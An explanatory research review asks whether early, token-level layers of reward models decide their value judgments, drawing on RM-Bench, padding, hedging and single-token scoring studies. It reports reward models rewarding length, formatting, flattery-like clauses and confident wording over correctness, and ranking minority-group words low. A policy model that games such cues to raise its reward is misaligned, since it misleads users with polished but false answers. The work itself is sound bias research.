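# Do early, token-level components of language models steer their value judgments?

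## What is being asked, and what do you need to know to follow it?

A reward model is a language model trained to give an answer a single score, meant to reflect how helpful, honest or safe the answer is. Developers use these scores to train other language models, so a fault in the scoring can pass into systems that the public uses. Studies from 2026 found that the first layers of reward models register cues such as bold text, length and exclamation marks. The question is whether the evidence supports the interpretation that these shallow cues decide which answer gets the higher score.

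*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example of a reward model scoring a false answer above a true one. The prompt asks why leaves change colour in autumn. One answer opens with "Sure!", runs over several paragraphs with key phrases in bold, and falsely claims that trees release a special "autumn hormone". The other correctly explains, in two plain sentences, that plants stop making chlorophyll as daylight decreases and that other pigments then become visible. FsfairX, an openly available reward model, scored the false answer -3.0312 and the true one -3.0468, where higher is better.

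The pair proves little by itself because the two answers differ in many ways. Length, bold text, paragraph breaks and the cheerful opening are surface cues, meaning properties a writer can change without changing what the answer says. But the answers also differ in truth and in how much they explain. FsfairX may have scored the false answer higher because of its formatting, or it may be that it didn't detect that the hormone was made up and gave a higher score for the extra detail. Shinoda and colleagues attribute the higher score to the formatting, and the ranking did reverse when they suppressed neurons that track surface cues. Isolating a single cue requires a matched pair, meaning two answers that differ only in that cue, such as the same text with and without bold.

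### How a reward model gets its scores

Developers usually start from a language model that can already write. They collect prompts with two answers each and a label showing which answer a person or another AI system preferred. They then replace the part of the network that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights until preferred answers tend to get higher numbers. This can take little training. *RRC* (2026), a paper on reward models for open-ended tasks, describes a single pass over 40,500 labelled examples in batches of 256, or about 160 adjustments of the weights.

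The link between scores and preferences is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) - r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(-x)).

The sigmoid turns the difference between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero gives one half. Because the formula uses only the difference, adding 100 to every score would leave every probability unchanged, so the minus signs in the leaf example carry no meaning. The difference there is -3.0312 - (-3.0468) = 0.0156, and sigmoid(0.0156) is about 0.504. The model's formula therefore gives the false answer a 50.4% chance of being preferred, which is close to even.

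For a sense of scale, *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which presents a software library for examining reward models, reports an average gap of 6.4 between the scores of the two answers in 200 helpfulness comparisons. The scores came from a different reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 6.4 corresponds to a 99.8% probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred.

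The false answer's small lead in the leaf example may come from rounding inside the network. The sample code in sfairXC's *FsfairX LLaMA3 RM v0.1*, the model's documentation page, loads the network in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory by keeping few digits. Between 2 and 4, bfloat16 can hold only multiples of 1/64, or 0.015625. Both leaf scores are multiples of 1/64, and they differ by 1/64. If Shinoda and colleagues ran the model in this format, which seems likely given these scores, the false answer won by the smallest lead the format allows in this range.

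The formula also determines how hard each example pushes on the weights during training. Training reduces the loss, which is -log P for the answer the rater preferred, and the push on the score difference is 1 - P. If a rater labelled the true leaf answer as better, P would be 0.496 and the push 0.504. If the true answer already led by 4 points, the push would be only 0.018. The loss contains no term for the reason behind a preference. If raters picked longer answers more often, scoring length higher would reduce the loss, just as scoring accuracy higher would.

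Reward models are used in reinforcement learning, where the language model in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. They are also used in best-of-N sampling, where a system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reward models can also label data. Shinoda and colleagues scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then used the highest-scoring answer as a good example and the lowest-scoring one as a bad example for further training. A lead of 0.0156 is negligible as a probability, but best-of-N sampling keeps the highest-scoring answer however small its lead. A very weak preference for bold text can therefore have visible effects when many candidates are close in quality.

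Some training needs no reward model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a program could check every answer, so the developers avoided a learned reward "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". Programs can rarely check explanations, advice or answers to moral questions, so developers depend on learned rewards for these.

### How an LLM judge differs

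An LLM judge is a language model prompted to evaluate answers, for instance by rating one from 1 to 10 or choosing the better of two. It gives its verdict as text and needs no special training on preferences. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how such judges grade mathematics, distinguishes pairwise ranking, where the judge compares two answers, from pointwise scoring, where it grades one answer on its own. A pairwise judge reads the two answers in some order, so the order itself can act as a surface cue. A standard reward model scores each answer separately.

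Generative reward models, which *RRC* studies, fall between reward models and judges. They learn from preference data, as reward models do, but write out a comparison, as judges do. One way to get a number from them is to take the probability the model assigns to the word naming the preferred answer.

Any claim about layers depends on whether the model evaluating an answer is a reward model or a judge that writes out its reasoning first. A reward model runs once over the finished answer and outputs a score. The judge runs once for every word it produces, and each new word goes back in at the first layer. A cue in the original answer can therefore reach the verdict through the judge's written comments as well as through its activations, the numbers the network computes along the way. Most work on where cues and preferences are located concerns reward models, where the path is simpler.

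### What happens inside the network

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Chatbots format text with Markdown, a plain-text notation that marks bold text with pairs of asterisks. The model therefore receives bold formatting as ordinary tokens. It turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers, called an embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in FsfairX).

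Each layer has two parts, or sublayers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe attention as the part that moves information from one token's position to another's. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Attention computes an output and adds it to the vector, and the MLP then does the same with the result:

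vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output.

The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel, because whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. So information that enters at layer 1 may have its effect at layer 2, at layer 30, or never.

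A reward model takes its score from the last position in the text, where attention has had access to every earlier token. If h is the final residual stream at that position, then

r = w·h + b.

Here w is a fixed list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. Moving h along w raises the score, while moving it at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged, so w is called the reward direction. The last step of an LLM judge turns h into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the verdict comes from comparing the scores of a few tokens, such as "A" and "B", so the judge has no single reward direction.

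Because h is a sum, the score is a sum too. Nadaf writes it as the contribution of the embedding plus one contribution from each attention and MLP sublayer, which makes 64 sublayer terms in a 32-layer model. The size of each term is the component's attribution, which measures only what the component itself adds along the reward direction. A component in layer 1 may add almost nothing along that direction and still affect the score a great deal, because every later layer receives its output through the residual stream. Researchers measure this wider influence with activation patching. They replace a component's output with its output on another text, run the rest of the network, and record how the score changes.

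### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of shallow features in reward models tend to run together three statements:

- Verdicts respond to surface cues. If someone adds bold text or length and leaves the content alone, the score changes.
- Early layers encode surface cues. From the activations in the first layers, a researcher can tell how long an answer is or how much bold text it has.
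- Early layers decide the verdict. What these layers register about surface cues settles which answer gets the higher score.

Researchers need only texts and scores to test whether verdicts respond to cues, and there is plenty of evidence that they do. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models. Testing where a model encodes such cues requires looking at its activations. Shinoda and colleagues did this and found that neurons correlated with such cues sit mostly in early layers. Testing whether early layers decide the verdict requires intervening inside the network. Nadaf reports that patching early components moved one reward model's score more than patching late ones. This seems to suggest that early layers decide the verdict, but what follows from such a result is disputable.

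The claim about deciding does not follow from the other two. Suppose that bold text raises the score and that layer 2 encodes bold text. Layer 2 also processes the rest of the answer, since the words "autumn hormone" pass through the same layers as the asterisks. Later layers might combine the amount of bold text with some estimate of accuracy, giving the bold text a large or small weight. They might also combine formatting and content into a representation of something like thoroughness, and the score might depend on that. In either case, bold text affects the verdict and early layers encode it, but the weighing happens later. It is unsurprising that early layers encode punctuation, since it enters the network there.

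### Encoding and use

A network encodes a cue if someone can read the cue off its activations, and uses the cue if changing it there changes the verdict. A network can encode a cue without using it. Suppose the final residual stream has only two numbers, the number of bold phrases and some measure of accuracy, and the reward direction is w = (0, 2). An answer with three bold phrases and an accuracy of 1 has h = (3, 1), so its score is w·h = 0 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 2. With ten bold phrases, h = (10, 1) and the score is still 2, even though anyone could read the number of bold phrases from h without error.

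Real networks can also encode information that has little effect on their output. Researchers often look for encoded information with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict some property of the text from the activations. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compared probes with interventions that swap activations between inputs. At nearly every location examined, the probes found information about how two noun phrases were related, but the interventions showed that only a few of those locations mattered for the model's output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the relation between a concept and a broader one that includes it was often readable in the model Qwen3 14B, but the directions that encoded this relation had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

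*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides a sharper contrast because it compares two representations within one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. At layer 21 of 80, the model has an orderly representation of its uncertainty about the next token, but pushing the activations along this representation barely changed the actual uncertainty. The model also represents how surprising the latest token was, and that representation did have a causal effect on the uncertainty. Both quantities were easy to read from the activations, so it took an intervention to find out which one the model used.

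Even a cue that the network uses may change few verdicts. If bold text adds 0.1 to a score, that is enough to reverse the leaf comparison, where the gap was 0.0156, but not a comparison between answers 6.4 points apart. To say that early layers decide verdicts, one therefore has to know how large their effect is compared with the usual gap between answers.

### Early in the network, early in the text

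"Early" can refer to depth in the network or, independently, to position in the text. The first layer processes the last word of an answer just as it processes the first. Attention in these models looks only backwards, so only the last position can draw on the whole text, which it can do from the first layer onwards. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of yes/no answers, therefore reads the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. Shinoda and colleagues also measured neurons at the last token, so the neurons they located in early layers are early in depth but as late as possible in the text.

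A token's position in the text does not determine which layer produces its effect. An opening "Sure!" may have its effect in any layer, and the first layer can register an exclamation mark at the very end of an answer. Similarly, when a judge favours whichever of two answers comes first, the cause is the position of the answers, which doesn't show which layers are responsible.

A token-level feature, such as the presence of asterisks, is one that a network can detect from individual tokens without interpreting the sentence. Early layers are a natural place to look for such features because little processing has happened by then, but the architecture also allows them in later layers.

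### What counts as a value judgment

"Value judgment" here covers two kinds of output. One is a score for quality or safety, such as the scores of the leaf answers. The other is a preference among moral or social values, such as choosing between an answer that puts individual freedom first and one that puts the welfare of the group first. Reward models produce both through the same calculation, r = w·h + b, which is a reason to study them together, but the inputs to that calculation may differ. Nadaf used comparisons of helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, and in many of these one answer is better by the standard in question. Two answers that rank freedom and welfare differently can both be accurate and well written, and without a difference in quality, a surface cue of the same size could have more influence on the result.

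## How far do length and formatting move the scores?

The first benchmarks for reward models could not separate style from quality. *RewardBench* (2024), the most widely used of them, contains chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model's accuracy is the share of prompts on which it scores the better answer higher. Researchers already knew that longer answers tended to win in preference data and that LLM judges also favoured them. But Liu, Yao and colleagues pointed out in *RM-Bench* (2024) that such benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. RewardBench is now close to saturation, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). Models score about 20 points lower on average on its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik,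 Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025).

### Style set against correctness

RM-Bench contains 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code, each with a correct and a wrong answer, most of them by GPT-4o. In chat, the wrong answers contain planted factual errors. In mathematics and code, they are failed attempts at the same problem. In safety, "correct" means refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. Each answer comes in three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one makes nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits:

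- Normal: both answers have the same style.
- Easy: the correct answer has the richer style, for example detailed against concise, or Markdown against plain text.
- Hard: the wrong answer has the richer style.

A reward model that scored only content would do equally well on Easy, Normal and Hard. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that a model that relies on length or Markdown does well on Easy and poorly on Hard. A model that responded only to style would get 100% on Easy, 0% on Hard and about 50% on Normal, where it would be guessing.

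Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, tested six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. Before any correction, their accuracies (in %) were:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 41.6 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 87.8 | 73.4 | 47.5 | 40.3 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 73.7 | 53.7 | 30.2 |
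| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 85.5 | 73.3 | 51.0 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 90.7 | 75.8 | 43.8 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 | 58.0 |

Four of the six models do worse than chance on Hard. Normal accuracy hardly varies, so the models are about equally good at telling right responses from wrong ones when style is equal, and they differ mainly in how much style affects their scores. A seventh model, built on Google's Gemma 2, showed a similar pattern, scoring 87.6% on Easy and 39.1% on Hard. FsfairX, the model from the leaf example, did too, scoring 86.5% and 43.3% in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

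A rough calculation puts the effects of style and correctness on one scale. If the score gap between a correct and a wrong answer in the same style follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the six models' average Normal accuracy of 74.2% implies that the correct answer leads by about 0.65 on average. If the richer style adds a fixed amount to the score, that amount is about 0.53 based on the average Easy accuracy of 88.1%, and about 0.74 based on the average Hard accuracy of 46.2%. Length and formatting together would then move these scores about as much as correctness does. The estimate is crude because it pools six models and four subjects, but it compares the sizes of the two effects better than the accuracies do.

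The same difference in length and formatting changes more verdicts in subjects where the model can barely tell right from wrong answers. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B averages 96.5% accuracy across the three splits in safety, but only 60.6% in mathematics and 54.5% in code. On the Hard split alone, Liu and colleagues found that its accuracy fell to 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, even though the styles differ less in length in those two subjects than in the others. Correct code answers average 503 tokens in the concise version and 664 with Markdown, compared with 25 and 385 in safety.

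A weakness of the Hard split, also visible in these length figures, is that its comparisons are not matched pairs. GPT-4o produced the concise versions by summarising, so they leave things out. In chat, a correct answer of about 40 tokens is compared with wrong answers averaging 406 tokens in plain text and 489 with Markdown. The plain-text safety answers have fewer than half as many tokens as the formatted ones. Removing asterisks and hash signs can hardly account for that difference, so the content probably changed too, though it was supposed to stay the same. A model that scores a long, informative answer with one error above a correct single sentence may be judging badly, but not necessarily because it is responding to length itself.

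Smaller edits give clearer evidence. Liu and colleagues used the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B to score three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding "highlighting the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the end of the false version raised its score to 4.66. That clause adds almost no information, but it moved the score almost twenty times as far as the error did. Liu and colleagues chose this single example to illustrate the problem. In a larger test of small edits, Sun and colleagues added minor politeness markers to wrong answers, and the Skywork model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%.

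### Padding a correct answer

Fein and colleagues isolated length more carefully, using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The model then rewrote each correct solution to be two to three times longer, averaging 477 words, with the same final answer. Each reward model scored all three solutions. If length made no difference, the longer correct solution would outscore the incorrect one as often as the short correct one does.

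| Reward model | Short correct beats incorrect (%) | Padded correct beats incorrect (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | -11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | -13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | -25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | -7.5 |

DeBERTa, an older reward model, showed the familiar length bias. It could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it usually scored the correct one higher once that solution was padded. The four newer models became less likely to prefer the correct solution when it was padded. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the 25-point fall means that on at least a quarter of the problems it scored the short correct solution above the incorrect one and the padded correct solution below it. Some of the drop may be justified, because a small language model did the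 padding and may have introduced mistakes or confusing passages. A reader might also reasonably find 477 words tedious for a school problem, but probably not worse than a wrong answer.

AllenAI-Llama-8B, which Sun and colleagues tested as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, had one of the largest gaps between Easy and Hard on RM-Bench. The richer style therefore raised its scores there, while padding lowered them on GSM8K. These findings are compatible if the model responds to what the extra words contribute. Padding repeats the same steps at greater length, whereas the detailed answers in RM-Bench contain information that the concise ones lack, and some also have Markdown. The results do rule out a fixed bonus for every additional token, since that would have raised the scores of the padded solutions too. If the network contains a token count, something else must affect how much that count changes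 the score.

Fein and colleagues also found that longer answers in RewardBench 2 tended to get higher scores from all five models. The rank correlation was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer models, including those that gave lower scores to padded mathematics answers. Among 64 candidate answers to the same prompt, length and score were barely correlated, with an average absolute correlation of 0.10 on general prompts and 0.08 on GSM8K. Part of the larger correlation may therefore come from differences between prompts, since prompts that call for long answers may also be ones on which answers score well.

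Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty on padding to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for long answers, and they call the result overcorrection. This is plausible, but their comparison can't establish the cause because DeBERTa differs from the newer models in architecture and size as well as in training data. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define overcorrection more strictly. A correction is an overcorrection if it lowers the true quality of answers from a language model trained with the corrected reward, without shifting that model's bias to another irrelevant feature. If the bias does shift, they call it substitution. In one of their experiments, a length penalty shortened a model's answers as intended but also made them more overconfident.

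### Hedged answers and familiar writing styles

Reward models also tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four question sets covering mathematics, academic subjects and general knowledge. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the newer models. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time, scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one in only 26.5% of comparisons on the multiple-choice version of GSM8K.

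Hedging expresses doubt about whether an answer is correct, so it isn't strictly a surface cue. Someone who knows the answer is right could reasonably prefer it without the hedge. Fein and colleagues therefore propose that any competent reward model should score correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers and unhedged wrong answers. The clearest violations occurred when both answers were wrong. The hedged version should score higher in that case, but Skywork-Llama-8B scored it higher in only 0.7% of comparisons on GSM8K and 2.4% on MMLU, a test of academic subjects.

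A subtler influence is resemblance to the writing of particular language models. To measure it, Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers to 2,400 prompts and calculated how probable each answer was under ten language models. If an answer is more probable under one model than under the others, it resembles that model's style. For language model m, the measure is

style match = log-probability per byte under m - median log-probability per byte under the other nine.

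The correlation between this number and the reward averaged about 0.1 in size for each of the five reward models, and for some individual language models it was 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Squared, these figures correspond to about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average and 4 to 16% in the stronger cases. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for padding or hedging because it has no matched pairs. Some language models write better answers than others, so an answer that resembles a better model's may deserve its higher score.

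### How well do surface cues predict what people choose?

In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of about 170,000 comparisons between chatbot replies, people chose the longer reply only slightly more often than the shorter one, so a reward model that tracked length would not simply be copying their choices. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, found that the rule "choose the longer reply" picked the preferred one in 51.8% of one sample of pairs and 52.9% of another. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, report that the preferred replies are only 2.87 words longer on average. Even so, their reward model's accuracy rose from 72% to 75% when they gave it the length of each reply as an extra input. Length may matter in some conversations and not in others, and a model that also reads the text can learn where it does.

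The simple rule also understates the effect because it treats a reply that is one word longer the same as one that is twice as long. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates the influence of length separately from accuracy and other features. An answer one standard deviation longer wins 60% of users' choices, while an answer rated 7 out of 10 for accuracy beats one rated 3 in 73% of cases. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these percentages into score differences of about 0.4 and 1.0, so one standard deviation of length matters about 40% as much to the average user as four points of accuracy. Users vary widely, and 16% give accuracy no weight.

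*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) likewise found that, of the features it measured, length had the strongest association with people's ratings. But together the features predicted individual choices only slightly better than guessing. Weights estimated from the first turn of conversations correctly predicted which of two later answers a person would prefer in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

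Choices that follow length also don't always reflect a considered preference for it. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that some users may vote based on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully. It also concedes that, with open-ended prompts, the influence of style is hard to separate from what users really want.

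### When length and structure are part of quality

A serious objection to calling any of this bias is that a longer explanation may cover more, and a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow. If so, a reward model that scores such answers higher is working as intended. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if the true quality of an answer does not depend on it once the prompt and the other measured features are held fixed. The definition is relative to a set of answers, so length could be spurious in padded answers to arithmetic problems and relevant in legal advice. They also point out that preference data alone cannot fully settle which features are spurious, since different accounts of quality can fit the same choices.

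*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares human and model judgments on the same matched pairs of answers, which differ in length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each cue, a language model rewrote answers to 100 prompts to strengthen the cue, then rewrote the results to weaken it again, so both answers in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair. The four reward models and three LLM judges favoured structured answers in 89.5% of cases and verbose ones in 60.1%.

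The larger preference, for structure, was less worrying because people liked lists too, and the four reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, and substantially on length. So how far a cue moves the score doesn't show how wrong the score is. Some of the models' preference for structure may come directly from their training data. In a sample of that data, raters chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers was structured.

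The main limit of matched pairs is that length is hard to change without changing content. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer is that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also mentions jogging, cycling and the stress hormone cortisol, and recommends at least 30 minutes a day. Anyone who prefers it may want the details rather than the length. Bold text is easier to isolate because a program can delete the asterisks without changing any words.

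*JudgmentBench* (2026) had the same difficulty with human judges. In its original comparisons, the better output was also longer in 99.3% of cases, and people chose the better output 66.9% of the time. The researchers then generated new versions of the weaker outputs that were longer than the better ones, and had the same people judge again. In the simplest model, the rate at which people choose the better output exceeds 50% by Q + L in the original comparisons and by Q - L after the reversal, where L is the part associated with length and Q is everything else. L is therefore half the difference between the two rates. But L is not a measure of bias, as *JudgmentBench* acknowledges, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and the regenerated ones may differ in quality.

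The GSM8K experiment largely avoids this problem by comparing correct solutions with incorrect ones. A correct solution should win whether padding improves a solution or makes it slightly worse. This makes the experiment the strongest behavioural evidence that length can distort verdicts, though it covers only questions that have a correct answer.

In other studies, whether favoring longer answers counts as bias depends on the standard of comparison. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of LLM judges in medicine, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one set of questions and up to 3 places better in longer conversations. Longer medical answers may be more complete, so this could be sound judgment. But *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred clinical answers were systematically longer and that preference was associated with worse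 results on safety-critical criteria. A model that copied those preferences would score well on agreement but badly on safety. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses separate tests for quality and human preference. The Hard split of RM-Bench sets style against quality, and Arena-StyleConflict sets style against human preference.

Choices between moral or social values usually have no wrong answer to check the scores against. Matched pairs can still reveal an error if the cue carries no argument. Bold text is no reason to put individual freedom above the welfare of the group, so if adding it reverses such a choice, there is an error whichever value one favours. Length is more ambiguous, since the added sentences may contain reasons. People also seem to give length more weight on such topics. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, length influenced ratings more, and relevance to the prompt influenced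 them less, in conversations about controversial subjects.

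## How much can a single word move a value judgment?

Comparing one-word answers shows how a reward model responds to the words themselves, because such answers leave little room for differences in length or formatting. Swapping "love" for "freedom" changes what the answer says, so a word is not strictly a surface cue. It is still a token-level feature, though, and large effects from single words would make it more plausible that token-level processing steers value judgments.

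### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Nine of the models were in the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard, and the tenth was the best 2-billion-parameter model on it. The four models built on Google's Gemma 2 have vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens, and the six built on Meta's Llama 3 family have about 128,000. These tokens include words, word fragments, computer code, emoji and blank space. Scoring all of them guarantees finding each model's highest and lowest one-token answers, without the researchers having to guess which words to try.

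Leaving out near-duplicates, these were the highest-scoring answers for two models by the same developer:

| GRM-Gemma2-2B | Score | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 4.56 | freedom | 3.36 |
| felicity | 4.47 | LOVE | 3.25 |
| love | 4.34 | LIFE | 3.20 |
| sonder | 4.22 | .life | 3.00 |
| Wonder | 4.19 | CONNECTION | 2.97 |
| HOPE | 4.16 | imagination | 2.84 |

"Sonder" is a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The presence of ".life", with its leading full stop, suggests that being well formed has little effect on how these models judge an answer.

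The two lists differ even more at the bottom. GRM-Gemma2-2B gave its lowest scores, down to -9.6, mainly to slurs and words for murder and sexual violence. GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code, with ".assertFalse" last at -11.4. Its second-lowest token was "homosexuals", although the prompt contains nothing hostile that could justify the penalty. Christian, Kirk and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups often occur in answers that raters rejected as unsafe, so the words themselves now lower the score. They did not test this against the training data.

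Some of the listed tokens differ only in capitalization. GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave "LOVE" 3.25, "Love" 2.67 and "love" 2.28. Writing "love" in all capitals raised the score by 0.97, almost as much as the 1.08 gained by replacing lowercase "love" with lowercase "freedom". Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these gaps correspond to preferences of about 73% and 75%. The effect of capitals varies, since "Freedom" scored slightly below "freedom", and in GRM-Gemma2-2B capitals added only about 0.2 to "love".

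Nadaf found an average gap of 6.4 points between two full answers scored by Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. The model's scores for single tokens have a standard deviation of 2.4, so if they followed a bell curve, two tokens picked at random would differ by about 2.7 points on average. For this model, even when one token is the entire answer and many of the alternatives are nonsense, changing it usually moves the score less than half as far as changing a full answer does. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens is much larger, at about 14 points in GRM-Gemma2-2B and 15 in GRM-Llama3.2-3B.

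### Disagreement between models and with people

Christian, Kirk and colleagues compared the models with people using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users. The models scored about 7,500 of the same items as answers to a similar prompt. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the website's users, so two models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, and a model agreed with the users about 65% of the time.

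"Unconditional love" ranked first for five of the models, "Sports bra" for one, and the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach" for another. The users' favourite, "Universe", ranked 320th on average among the models. "Black people" ranked around 203rd among the users and 6,591st on average among the models. The website's users are not a representative sample, and they also saw pictures, so some disagreement with the models is unsurprising. But this doesn't explain why the models disagreed with each other, since they all scored the same text.

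The scores separate good answers more finely than bad ones. In all ten models, most tokens are bunched at low scores and a few are spread across high scores, although the skew is barely noticeable in one model. Agreement with people was also better among the 100 items that people ranked highest (0.19) than among the 100 they ranked lowest (0.08). People ranked the Holocaust last, while most models placed it much higher. Christian, Kirk and colleagues point out that finer distinctions at the top may be appropriate, since reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards high-scoring answers. But differences at the bottom also matter for steering a model away from harm.

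### What changes when the question is about the worst thing

Replacing "greatest" with "worst" in a prompt tests whether a word has a fixed value for the model. Christian, Kirk and colleagues ran this test using published lists that rate the emotional tone of words. The models scored positive words higher than negative ones when the prompt said "greatest" or "best", and negative words higher when it said "worst". A fixed bonus for each pleasant word would have produced the same ranking for every prompt, so the models must combine the answer with the question. The token "war" starts with the same embedding for both prompts, and only attention can bring in the information that the question was about the worst thing.

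The reversal is incomplete. Many tokens, including pieces of code and some names of minority groups, scored low for both questions. A few scored high for both, such as "depends", "impossible" and "sonder". Part of a token's score therefore seems not to depend on the question.

The question also changed which differences in tone mattered most. With "greatest", a step up in tone raised the score more among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models, and with "best" in nine. With "worst", scores were more sensitive to tone among negative words, but only in five models. Christian, Kirk and colleagues compare this to a framing effect in people, who attend more to attractions when choosing a holiday and more to drawbacks when cancelling one. The comparison is weak for negative questions, since only half the models fit it. The researchers also suggest that asking raters which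 answer is better, and never which is worse, may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers.

### Do common words get higher scores?

Using word frequencies from the British National Corpus, Christian, Kirk and colleagues found that more common words tended to score higher. This could simply reflect the fact that positive words are more common in English, so they repeated the analysis while controlling for emotional tone. The number of models, out of ten, with a statistically significant effect changed as follows:

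| Prompt | Before controlling for tone | After controlling for tone |
|---|---|---|
| "best thing" | 10 | 2 |
| "greatest thing" | 8 | 5 |
| "worst thing" | 7 | 8 |

The paper likens this to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they have often encountered. It suggests that the probabilities a language model learned before preference training may affect its scores as a reward model. After the adjustment, the evidence for this is good with "worst" but poor with "best". The effect of word frequency is also hard to isolate, because common words may be more natural answers to a simple question. Rare words such as "felicity" and "sonder" also appear near the top of one list, so frequency is at most one influence among several.

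### Agency and communion

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" in the two GRM models led to a second study. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked whether such differences come from the base model, the language model from which a developer builds the reward model. The 2025 analysis had left this unclear. Base model alone accounted for 27% of the variation in how similar two models' rankings were. In a regression that also included leaderboard position, the coefficient for base model was only 0.05, compared with 0.69 for position. But the three highest-placed models all used Gemma 2 and the next six all used Llama, so the effects of base model and leaderboard position are hard to separate in that sample.

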